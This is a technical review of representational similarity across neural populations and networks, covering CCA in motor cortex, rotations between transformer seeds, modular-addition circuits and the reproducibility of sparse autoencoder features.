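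To align a new recording for these decoders, the researchers have to know each trial's target, because they pair its trials with earlier ones for the same target. CCA then maps the new activity to the earlier activity at the same moment of a reach to the same target. If the monkey always reaches in the same way, a decoder can do well whenever the target and the time within the trial can be decoded from both recordings. To check that reusing trials did not inflate their results, Safaie and colleagues used separate trials for alignment, training and testing. Accuracy hardly changed, but the alignment trials still had target labels.

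Other methods and behaviours give similar results. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* (2022) reports decoding across animals and sessions. Jiang et al. (2025), in *Extracting Task-Relevant Preserved Dynamics from Contrastive Aligned Neural Recordings*, fitted a shared linear dynamical system that generalised to new sessions and animals and decoded at least as well as models trained from scratch. *Neural Representational Consistency Emerges from Probabilistic Neural-Behavioral Representation Alignment* (2025) reports preserved representations in monkey M1 and premotor cortex in a zero-shot test, with no further fitting to the new data. A zero-shot test is harder than CCA followed by a decoder, but similar movements could still explain the result.

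### Similar movements and trial timing

The main objection to all three studies is that similar movements and trial timing could produce correlated activity without a shared mechanism. If hand velocity can be decoded from two populations and the hands move the same way, the decoded velocities must correlate. Timing also adds to the correlation. In the 2018 study, Gallego and colleagues found directions in which activity depended on progress through the trial and was nearly identical for every task and target. These directions accounted for more variance than those related to the target.

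The pairing of trials also limits what CCA can detect. A left reach on one day is paired with an arbitrary left reach on another, so on average the covariance between the two recordings depends only on the mean response to each target at each time point. With eight targets and the 15 time points per trial in the 2023 study, there are at most 120 distinct mean responses, and smoothing makes those at neighbouring time points nearly the same.

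A rough calculation, not taken from the papers, shows why this matters. If smoothing leaves three or four independent values per trial, the mean responses span about 24 to 32 dimensions. According to random-matrix theory, the four largest canonical correlations between two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of that space would average about 0.8 to 0.9. Trial-to-trial noise would lower both this average and the within-session ceiling. The calculation assumes that all smooth response patterns are equally likely, which is not true of real neurons, but it suggests that a ratio of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks.

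Random stretches of a recording are too weak a control here, because they remove the shared timing and targets along with everything else. In 2020, Gallego and colleagues ran several stricter controls:

- They multiplied each trial's latent activity by a cosine wave that lasted one trial. This kept the activity smooth and the targets distinct, but no fixed linear map can undo it. The canonical correlations and the decoding accuracy both fell.
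- They aligned the average activity for each trial and then applied that alignment to the full time courses. The correlations were lower than with the normal method, so the layout of the targets is not enough to explain them.
- They simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of the hand. These aligned less well than real ones. However, such neurons carry only about three independent signals, and the score averages four correlations, which may account for some of the difference.

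Safaie and colleagues also used a less structured task, in which monkeys made sequences of reaches to random positions. They matched similar reaches between animals and obtained up to 29 conditions instead of eight. With 29 conditions, the same rough calculation gives a score of only about 0.5 for unrelated activity, yet the similarity between monkeys held across the whole range of conditions. This is good evidence that the result is not just an effect of having too few distinct inputs. The effect of similar movements remains, because the researchers selected the reaches for their similarity.

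Latent activity while the monkeys planned a reach was about as similar across monkeys as activity during the movement, and a classifier trained on one monkey predicted a second monkey's intended target almost as well as a classifier trained on the second monkey. Feedback from the moving arm cannot explain similarity that appears before the arm moves. However, the monkeys had seen the same targets and were preparing similar reaches, so their neural populations had similar information to represent.

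A good alignment may reveal little about the shape of the underlying activity. *Transformations of the spatial activity manifold convey aversive information in CA3* (2026), a study of the hippocampus, tested a similar alignment procedure on simulated neurons whose latent activity was known. Aligning a twisted ring with a periodic spiral worked about as well as aligning two similar rings. Alignment failed when the underlying activity represented an incompatible task or was too noisy. In these simulations, both populations had to represent the task accurately for alignment to succeed, but they did not have to represent it in the same way. Gallego and colleagues expected that no linear map could compensate for a fundamental, nonlinear change. The cosine control shows that some nonlinear changes prevent alignment in motor cortex, but not that all of them would.

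Safaie and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether similar behaviour is enough to produce similar latent activity. They trained recurrent networks of 300 units to reproduce the monkeys' reaches, and penalised some of them for having high canonical correlations with a network trained earlier. The penalised networks reached just as accurately, but their latent activity was less similar, so similar behaviour does not guarantee similar latent activity.

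They take this as support for their view that genetically specified circuits, common to a species, constrain the latent activity. The unpenalised networks weaken that conclusion, because they started from independent random weights and shared no evolutionary history, yet their latent activity aligned better than that of the penalised networks. A common architecture, task and training method may be enough to make two networks find similar solutions, and the recordings cannot distinguish that explanation from a genetic one.

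## Transformers compared through a fitted linear map

If a fixed linear map converts one transformer's activations into those of a copy trained from a different seed, then their shared architecture, task and training are enough to produce the agreement, without anything like shared genes. Linear maps fit well for some pairs of transformers but not all.

### When similar outputs imply a linear map

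A theorem by Roeder and colleagues gives one reason to expect a linear map between two language models. If the models' last layers have the same width and the models assign identical probabilities, an invertible matrix turns one last layer into the other, provided that the outputs supply enough independent equations. The theorem does not extend to earlier layers, and no two training runs give identical probabilities.

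Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether two models have similar representations when their probabilities are close but not identical. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. They proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations, so two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations.

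This can happen with unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives an output a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, which weights each log-ratio by the output's probability. The theorem's equations use log-ratios without these weights, and one of them is off by log 1,000, or about 6.9. If such errors vary from input to input, no fixed matrix can correct them. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance between output distributions that, when small, does imply similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

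### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for a map that only rotates. (Strictly, it also allows a reflection.) For centred activation matrices X and Y with the same inputs and the same number of columns, it finds the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

A rotation R does not change the norm of X, so ‖XR − Y‖² expands to ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), and only the last term depends on R. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition AΣBᵀ, the trace is largest at R = ABᵀ, where it equals the sum of the singular values.

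CCA uses the singular values of the same product after whitening both matrices, which lets it stretch weak directions. In the four-neuron example, network A carries z₁ and z₂, network B carries 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂, and both canonical correlations are 1. The best rotation maps A's two signals onto B's two active neurons, so it predicts z₁ where B has 2z₁ + z₂, and z₂ where B has z₁ + z₂. The errors are z₁ + z₂ and z₁, with a total variance of 3, compared with 7 for B. The rotation explains 57 per cent of B's variance, while an unrestricted linear map explains all of it.

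A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so researchers should fit it on some inputs and test it on others. In a space that large, a few unrelated noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so a rotation can map one small set of them almost exactly onto another, but the match disappears on new inputs.

### Rotations between copies of one transformer

McCann fitted rotations between copies of two transformers. One has 104,448 parameters, reads sequences of brackets, and tracks how deeply they nest. Five copies of it share the same frozen input and output weights, and another five have no weights in common. The other transformer is Pythia-70m, which has nine public copies with different seeds.

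To test whether features carry over, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the others. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, and its decoder sums one direction per feature, called a decoder column, weighted by those strengths. Explained variance measures how well the output reconstructs the activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean activation. A reconstruction with the same variance as the activation but uncorrelated with it would score −1, because the error would have twice the activation's variance.

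| | Small model, shared input and output weights | Small model, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of R from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Expected distance for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |
| Explained variance without alignment | negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after one rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

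The distances for Pythia vary little, with 80 per cent lying between 31.94 and 32.03 across 56 combinations of a pair of copies and a site in the network. Renumbering the neurons could give the same distance, but McCann also looked for the closest renumbering to each rotation and found it 29.6 away on average. This figure would be close to 0 if the copies differed only by a renumbering.

The claim that the rotations are uniformly random also relies on their eigenvalues. McCann compared these with the eigenvalues of random rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and got p-values of about 1.000 for all 56 combinations. These p-values are too high, because a valid test on truly random rotations would give values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test assumes independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are more evenly spaced.

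If the rotations are uniformly random, that is evidence only that the coordinates are arbitrary. It does not show that the copies have anything in common, because fitting a rotation between two matrices of independent noise would also give a uniformly random one.

### Reconstruction and firing patterns

The recovery after rotation is weaker evidence that the copies share features than it appears, because of a control in the same paper. McCann gave the small model's autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the original activations, and the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. The noise contains no bracket sequences or features, so an autoencoder can score almost as well as it did after the rotation if its input has the right covariance. A rotation that lined up the principal components by rank, without pairing any inputs, might achieve most of the recovery.

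A difference in means could also play a part. McCann centred the activations before fitting the rotation, which may correct this difference in the aligned test but not in the unaligned one. Overfitting is a smaller concern. The paper doesn't describe any held-out inputs for the rotation, but if the Pythia fits used all 65,536 tokens in the sample, they had 128 tokens per dimension.

Firing patterns are a better test because they depend on individual inputs. McCann ran the same autoencoder on two copies and correlated how strongly each feature fired on each token. In Pythia, the mean correlation at each site was 0.01 to 0.08 without alignment and 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation. Depending on the site, 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. One rotation therefore recovers a substantial part of the agreement between copies, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

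Similar activations also do not imply that the components producing them have similar effects. In the small model, McCann aligned the weights of two copies as well as possible, then used the effect of removing each of ten components from one copy to predict the effect of removing it from the other. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the copies' outputs were nearly identical. Ten components give a rough estimate, and the alignment was imperfect, but the result suggests that copies with the same behaviour distribute computation differently across their attention heads and layers.

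According to the abstract, a rotation also transfers steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. However, the experiments test only unrotated vectors. On Pythia, these vectors changed the outputs of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as the outputs of the copy they came from. This confirms that the copies' coordinates do not match, but it does not show that rotating the vectors makes them transfer.

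McCann also compared two checkpoints of one Pythia run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The autoencoder's explained variance was 0.91 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, which McCann describes as about half of what separates two seeds. That comparison can mislead, because a distance of 16.8 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between each axis and its rotated image, compared with about 0 for two seeds. Coordinates can therefore stay fairly similar through most of training, and an autoencoder can still fail when moved between checkpoints.

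### Decoder columns that match too well

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each copy and found the closest match to each decoder column in the other copies' dictionaries. At Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of columns had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had a mean cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. In the small model's later layers, the figures were 98 per cent and 0.89. The paper's explanation is that the decoders agree while each encoder reads from rotated coordinates.

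This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rotations. The decoder produces the reconstruction, so if a rotation maps one copy's activations onto another's, it must also rotate the decoder columns that reconstruct them. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its image has a magnitude of around 0.04. Among 4,096 columns, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.16, far below 0.9.

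Both results could be right if the decoder columns hardly moved from a common starting point. Sparse autoencoders usually start with random decoder columns. If every autoencoder in the study started with the same random columns, those columns would have matched before training, whatever the transformers had learned. A dictionary of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions can reconstruct most activations without those directions moving far, provided that the encoder adapts to the model. Such an encoder would then fail on another copy, as McCann observed.

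The paper does not describe how the autoencoders were initialised, so the common start is only a guess, though it would be easy to check. If it is right, columns with the same index will usually match across dictionaries, and giving each autoencoder its own random start will make most of the matches disappear.

The study is a single-author preprint, so independent replication matters more than usual. In a summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann invites scrutiny of the claim about random rotations and says the account would be refuted if a rotation failed to improve reconstruction for a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. This test is too easy, because a rotation that only matched the covariances would probably pass. A replication would be more informative if it used held-out inputs, separate random starts for the autoencoders and a covariance-only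 rotation as a null control.

### Modular addition with different frequencies

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. For example, 96 + 3 = 2 modulo 97. A network can represent a number a as a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. If the network scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the right answer gets the highest score. When p is an odd prime, any frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 works.

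Two networks can use different frequencies and both always give the right answer. With p = 5, there are two frequencies to choose from, each with its own cosine pattern for the sum.

| Sum | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Each column averages to zero, and the products of the two columns add up to 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, so the patterns are uncorrelated. The same holds for the sine patterns, and for any sine with any cosine. If one network represents the sum only with frequency 1 and another only with frequency 2, all their canonical correlations are 0, even though each representation determines the sum completely. Doubling the angle turns frequency 1 into frequency 2, but this is not a linear operation on the angle's sine and cosine.

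The two networks also rank the wrong answers differently. If the sum is 0, frequency 1 gives the second-highest score to 1 and 4, while frequency 2 gives it to 2 and 3. When both networks assign nearly all the probability to the right answer, this difference hardly affects the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues proved that networks can have nearly equal outputs even when no linear map connects their representations, and these two networks are an example.

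### Transplanting activations between networks

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) compares fifteen networks trained on addition modulo 97 from different seeds. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 units, and each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs, so these are not transformers. All fifteen grokked, meaning they reached high accuracy on new pairs of numbers only long after memorising most of the training pairs.

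The strongest frequencies differed from seed to seed. For each pair of seeds, Mehendale and Chopra also compared the 60 leading directions of the first layer's weights in the space of inputs. This space has 194 axes, one for each value of each of the two numbers. The axes mean the same thing in every network, so this comparison, unlike most between seeds, does not depend on arbitrary coordinates. The mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.466, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. (Raw overlap uses the mean squared cosine instead, for which chance would be 60/194, or 0.31.) The networks did share a few directions. On average, about six of the 60 had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 1.4 expected by chance.

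They then tested whether network B could use network A's hidden activations. They rotated A's activations and passed the result to B's output weights. They fitted the rotation on A's training inputs and measured accuracy on its test inputs, so the accuracy could not come from memorising the test inputs.

| Source of the hidden activations | Map | Accuracy with network B's output weights |
|---|---|---|
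| Another grokked network | Fitted rotation | 95.8% |
| Another grokked network | None | 1.0% |
| Another grokked network | Random rotation | 0.9% |
| Untrained network | Fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| Network trained on random labels | Fitted rotation | 0.7% |
| Network trained on multiplication | Fitted rotation | 1.4% |

Chance is 1.0 per cent. In the controls, a rotation fitted to an untrained network fails, so the fitting step does not solve the task by itself, and network A must already have learned addition.

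Mehendale and Chopra conclude that networks trained from different seeds share one hidden representation up to a rotation. Their CKA scores rule out an exact rotation, because CKA does not change under rotation and would be 1 if one hidden layer were a rotated copy of another. CKA was 0.096 between grokked networks, lower than the 0.142 between two untrained ones.

The transplant can succeed anyway because the output weights use only part of the hidden activity. If a unit squares cos x + cos y, where x and y are the angles of the two numbers, the result is

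1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

Only cos(x + y) depends on the sum of the numbers, and it accounts for 40 per cent of the unit's variance. The output weights have to cancel the rest, which can differ between seeds without affecting the answer.

Accuracy can also stay high when the outputs change, because the right output only has to be the largest. In these networks, Mehendale and Chopra found that 65 of the 128 leading weight directions were enough to preserve accuracy at step 20,000, but keeping the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values required 122 directions. They report accuracy for the transplants but not how far the outputs changed.

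Small layers lower CKA, so even two networks with the same mixture of units would not have scored near 1, and the low score does not prove a deep difference either. For two independent samples of N units from the same population, the estimate for limited neurons becomes CKA ≈ 1/(1 + (D + 1)/N), where D is the population's effective number of dimensions. For untrained units of this kind, D is about 730, which gives a CKA of 0.15, close to the observed 0.142. If trained units were equally large, perfectly tuned to single frequencies and evenly spread over all 48, D would be about 280 and CKA about 0.31. The observed 0.096 is well below this, probably because the seeds emphasise different frequencies and some units are much larger than others.

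The training objective may explain why transplants work here despite the differences. These networks learn to output exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer, and leaving out any frequency changes such outputs by about 14 per cent. Each network therefore uses nearly all the frequencies, so any two share most of them. Mehendale and Chopra also trained one-layer transformers with cross-entropy, an objective that rewards a high probability for the right answer and does not require every frequency. In these, about four frequencies held 90 per cent of the embedding's power. If each transformer picked four of the 48 at random, about 70 per cent of pairs would share none, and a linear map could not connect those pairs' representations of the sum. Mehendale and Chopra did not report transplants between the transformers, which would be a harder test of the method.

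### Rotational modes in transformers

Schiffman found such differences in three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53. Schiffman extracted a core from each transformer, averaged its activations over all inputs with the same answer, and fitted a linear operator that maps each answer's average to the next answer's average. If a network represents the answer with frequency k, this operator has a pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, at angles of ±2πk/53. Each pair is one rotational mode, so the eigenvalues identify the frequencies in use.

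The eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle around epoch 800, when the networks grokked. All three networks had more than the one mode they needed, and the modes differed between networks. No rotation or stretch can remove this difference, so it is stronger evidence than near-zero weight similarity or chance-level subspace overlap that the runs differ in substance.

More training can shrink the difference. Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of modes approached the maximum of 26. Turning off weight decay soon after grokking kept the cores compact.

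Schiffman explains the growth by showing that weight decay favours spreading amplitude across modes. If m equally useful modes together supply a fixed margin between the right answer and the others, each needs only 1/m of the amplitude that a single mode would need. The sum of the squared amplitudes is then m × (1/m)², or 1/m of the single-mode value. Two networks that both use nearly all 26 modes have nearly the same response patterns available, so their canonical correlations should be high. Whether two runs differ in substance can therefore depend on when training stops.

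### Grammatical number in six language models

Raw overlap is undefined between language models of different widths, but researchers can still compare the signals the models carry. Schiffman did this for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Their layers range from 768 to 5,120 dimensions. The 1,200 prompts included phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", where the second noun differs from the subject in grammatical number. The target output was the models' preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was".

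In every model, the core was a single axis in a late layer. The table shows how interventions on this axis affected subject-verb agreement. The score is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a prompt with a singular subject does, so 0.5 is chance.

| Intervention | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the axis | 0.92 to 1.00 |
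| Remove the axis | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Flip the sign along the axis | 0.02 to 0.09 |

In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Removing the axis pushes agreement well below chance, so the rest of the activation still affects the choice of verb. That remainder may encode whether the second noun is singular or plural, which favors the wrong verb in these prompts.

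With one axis per model, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation between the models' positions along their axes. Schiffman reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Any two axes that separate singular from plural prompts will correlate, so these values need a baseline. If each model's position were just the subject's number plus independent Gaussian noise, the scores for keeping only the axis would imply correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The correlations within GPT-2 are well above this range. This baseline is enough to explain the low end of the range between families, although Schiffman found that the correlations remained positive after removing the effects of both nouns' number.

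### An operator that transfers between model families

Schiffman also tested the same six models on a task with more than one step. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that John appears twice and predict Mary. Cores extracted at the end of the sentence had 7 to 21 dimensions. After Schiffman removed the effects of the task variables and sentence templates, the three leading canonical correlations between models averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52. With shuffled prompts, they averaged 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23. The cores therefore share more than the answer, but they are far from identical.

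A second analysis used two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence. Using only ordinary prompts, Schiffman fitted a matrix A to predict the later core's state from the earlier core's state. Schiffman then replaced the earlier core's state with its state from a matching prompt in which the other name repeats. The matrix predicted 61 to 87 per cent of the resulting change in the later core, compared with about 0 per cent for a matrix fitted on shuffled pairs.

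Transferring this matrix to another model requires a change of coordinates at both positions. If W₁ converts the first model's core coordinates into the second's at the repeated name, and W₂ does the same at the end, the transferred matrix is W₂AW₁⁻¹. Schiffman aligned the models using activations recorded without interventions, and found that matrices transferred from other models predicted 60 per cent of the target model's response on average. The target's own matrix predicted 77 per cent, and matrices transferred through shuffled alignments predicted 0 per cent.

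This is a harder test than correlating two sets of activations, because the transferred operator has to predict how a model responds to an intervention. Part of its success could still come from a single variable, namely which name repeats. Schiffman reports that each model's own operator removed 55 to 78 per cent of the error left by the best single fixed direction. Combined with the average of 77 per cent, this implies that one direction explains roughly 30 per cent of the response. The transferred operator explains about twice as much, so the model families probably also share some of the finer relationship between the two cores.

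## Sparse autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same activations

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model can be compared directly, whereas comparing two transformers required a fitted map because their axes did not correspond. The autoencoders all reconstruct the same activations, so axis 5 is the same neuron in every comparison and the cosine between two directions is meaningful. Even so, autoencoders that differ only in their seed learn partly different directions. One proposed explanation is that they find the same subspaces but different bases within them, which would mean that training determines only the subspaces.

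### Principal components with equal variance

Principal component analysis is the simplest example of an undetermined basis. When several components have equal variance, any rotation of their axes is equally valid. The software still returns one particular set of axes because the variances in a finite sample are never exactly equal.

Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 datasets from a two-dimensional Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and the resulting principal components pointed in all directions. If the true variances are equal, each new sample gives a new random orientation, however large the sample is.

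They also propose a rule for variances that are close but not equal. It compares a Gaussian model in which two neighbouring components have separate variances with one in which they share a variance, and penalises the first for its extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, the rule treats the variances as equal if the smaller is less than 21 per cent below the larger. With 10,000 samples, the threshold from their formula is about 8 per cent. All but one of the standard datasets they checked had at least one pair of components whose difference was below the threshold, sometimes among the largest components.

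The rule is conservative. At a gap of 21 per cent with 1,000 samples, the usual large-sample formula gives a typical error of about 8° in each axis's direction, so the axes are imprecise but far from arbitrary.

### When a subspace is stable

A tiny change in a matrix can turn its leading axis a long way. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) illustrates this with a pair of matrices like these:

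```
[ 1.01  0    ]         [ 1     0.01 ]
[ 0     0.99 ]         [ 0.01  1    ]
```

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, but their leading eigenvectors are 45° apart: (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1)/√2 for the second. The largest singular value of the difference between the matrices is 0.014, which is comparable to the gap of 0.02 between the first matrix's eigenvalues.

A theorem that Per-Åke Wedin proved in 1972 makes the role of the gap precise. Let M be a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let E be the noise added to it, with largest singular value ‖E‖. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the subspace spanned by the first r singular vectors of M and the corresponding subspace of M + E. If ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁, then

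sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖).

The only gap in this formula is between the singular values inside the subspace and those outside it, so the values inside can be arbitrarily close together.

For example, suppose the first matrix also had a third direction with variance 0.1. (For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues.) The gap between the first two variances and the third would be 0.89, so noise of size 0.014 would give sin θ ≤ 0.014/0.876, or 0.016. The plane of the first two components would tilt by less than 1°, while the axes within it could turn by 45°. After a 45° turn, the cosine between the old and new first components would be 0.71, but the raw overlap between the planes would be above 0.999.

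Wedin's theorem shows how unstable directions can lie in a stable subspace, although it does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders because they are not computed from singular vectors.

### What the autoencoder learns, and how to match its features

For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes the feature strengths z and the reconstruction ĥ as follows:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

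Training minimises the squared error of ĥ. There are usually many more features than neurons, so σ has to keep most strengths at zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. An older design uses a ReLU and adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths, known as an L1 penalty.

Sparsity can settle an ambiguity that principal component analysis cannot. Suppose that every activation in a plane lies on one of two perpendicular lines through the origin, with equal variance along each. Principal component analysis cannot identify these lines, because the variance is the same in every direction in the plane. A sparse dictionary can, because it needs only one feature to reconstruct each activation if its directions lie along the lines, but two if they are rotated by 45°. If the activations instead point evenly in all directions, rotating the whole dictionary does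 not increase the loss, so the basis is again undetermined.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A faster method pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features end up with the same one. With either method, researchers usually count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46°. This is a strict threshold in a high-dimensional space. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

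### Dictionaries that share less than half their features

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the outputs of feed-forward layers. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They matched features between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder columns. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine above 0.7 each time.

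For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared about 30 per cent of their features. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42 per cent. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the group behind the study, gave 53 per cent for the same layer, dictionary size and stated definition of a shared feature, so these percentages are less precise than they appear.

Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones.

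Paulo and Belrose also warn that a shared random seed can make comparisons of this kind misleading. DeepMind used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another group match features between layers. A shared seed is also the suspected cause of McCann's closely matching decoder columns.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable figure in *Position*, which argues that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders trained on language-model activations reached a score of 0.80. This score is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of features above a threshold. If 70 per cent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30 per cent of the features would have no match under the 0.7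 rule.

### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the 768-dimensional activations of layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and each run used a billion tokens in the same order. With 96 runs, one can estimate how often each individual feature reappears across runs.

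One run served as the anchor. The reappearance rate of each of its features is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. A feature is stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more dictionaries) and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). Several anchor features could match the same decoder column, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same result.

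The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, much higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, but these dictionaries were smaller and the rule ignored the encoder. Most features came back in nearly every run or in almost none. The paper's tables differ slightly for the same setting, listing 8 or 10 per cent of features as unstable and 45 or 52 per cent as stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by masking some of each, which means setting their strengths to zero. Unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Masking the unstable features still reduced the explained variance only slightly, while masking the stable ones reduced it much more. When the researchers fed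 the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2, its error in predicting the next token increased modestly with unstable features masked and considerably more with stable ones masked.

Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from text that activated it. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of explanations for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent for unstable features and 32.0 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

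Instability persisted with more training, with the unstable share levelling off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens in the main setting. The share also varied with the design and the model. It rose from 5 to 12 per cent as k increased from 32 to 80. With an L1 penalty it was below 1 per cent, but those autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than the main TopK design. Across other models, layers and dictionary sizes, it ranged from 0.5 per cent in one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47 per cent in the largest dictionary for one layer of Pythia-160M.

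### Do unstable features span the same subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features, although they rarely reappear one by one, together span a lower-dimensional subspace that does reappear. Their evidence starts with the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. Put the decoder columns of the set into a matrix, take its singular values and divide each by their sum to get p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is

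exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The measure equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It also depends on the number of vectors, so the comparison used sets of equal size.

The table gives their effective ranks, converted to dimensions. The last two columns are a calculation that is not in the paper, with the effective rank used as the dimension k of a subspace. The first gives the average raw overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, and the second gives the minimum possible raw overlap.

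| Reappearance rate of the features | Effective rank | Chance overlap | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 451 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| At most 0.05 | 498 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| At least 0.95 | 621 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| At least 0.99 | 617 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The unstable features use fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but 498 dimensions is still about two thirds of the 768-dimensional space. Chance overlap is k/d, so two unrelated subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.65. Any two subspaces of this size must share at least 228 dimensions. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, where chance overlap is 0.0008.

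A statistically significant overlap doesn't show that two subspaces are much alike either. The variance formula of Yamagiwa and colleagues gives a standard deviation of less than 0.001 for the overlap of random subspaces this large. An overlap of 0.66 would therefore be more than ten standard deviations above chance, even though the subspaces would be hardly more alike than unrelated ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues do not report a raw overlap. They take the r leading singular directions of the unstable features in one run, with projector Pₐ, and calculate how much of the unstable features' squared length in another run falls within them:

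transfer = ‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²,

where the columns of Xₛ are the second run's unstable features. They plot this against r, alongside the same quantity within a single run, and conclude that the directions from one run approximate those of the others accurately.

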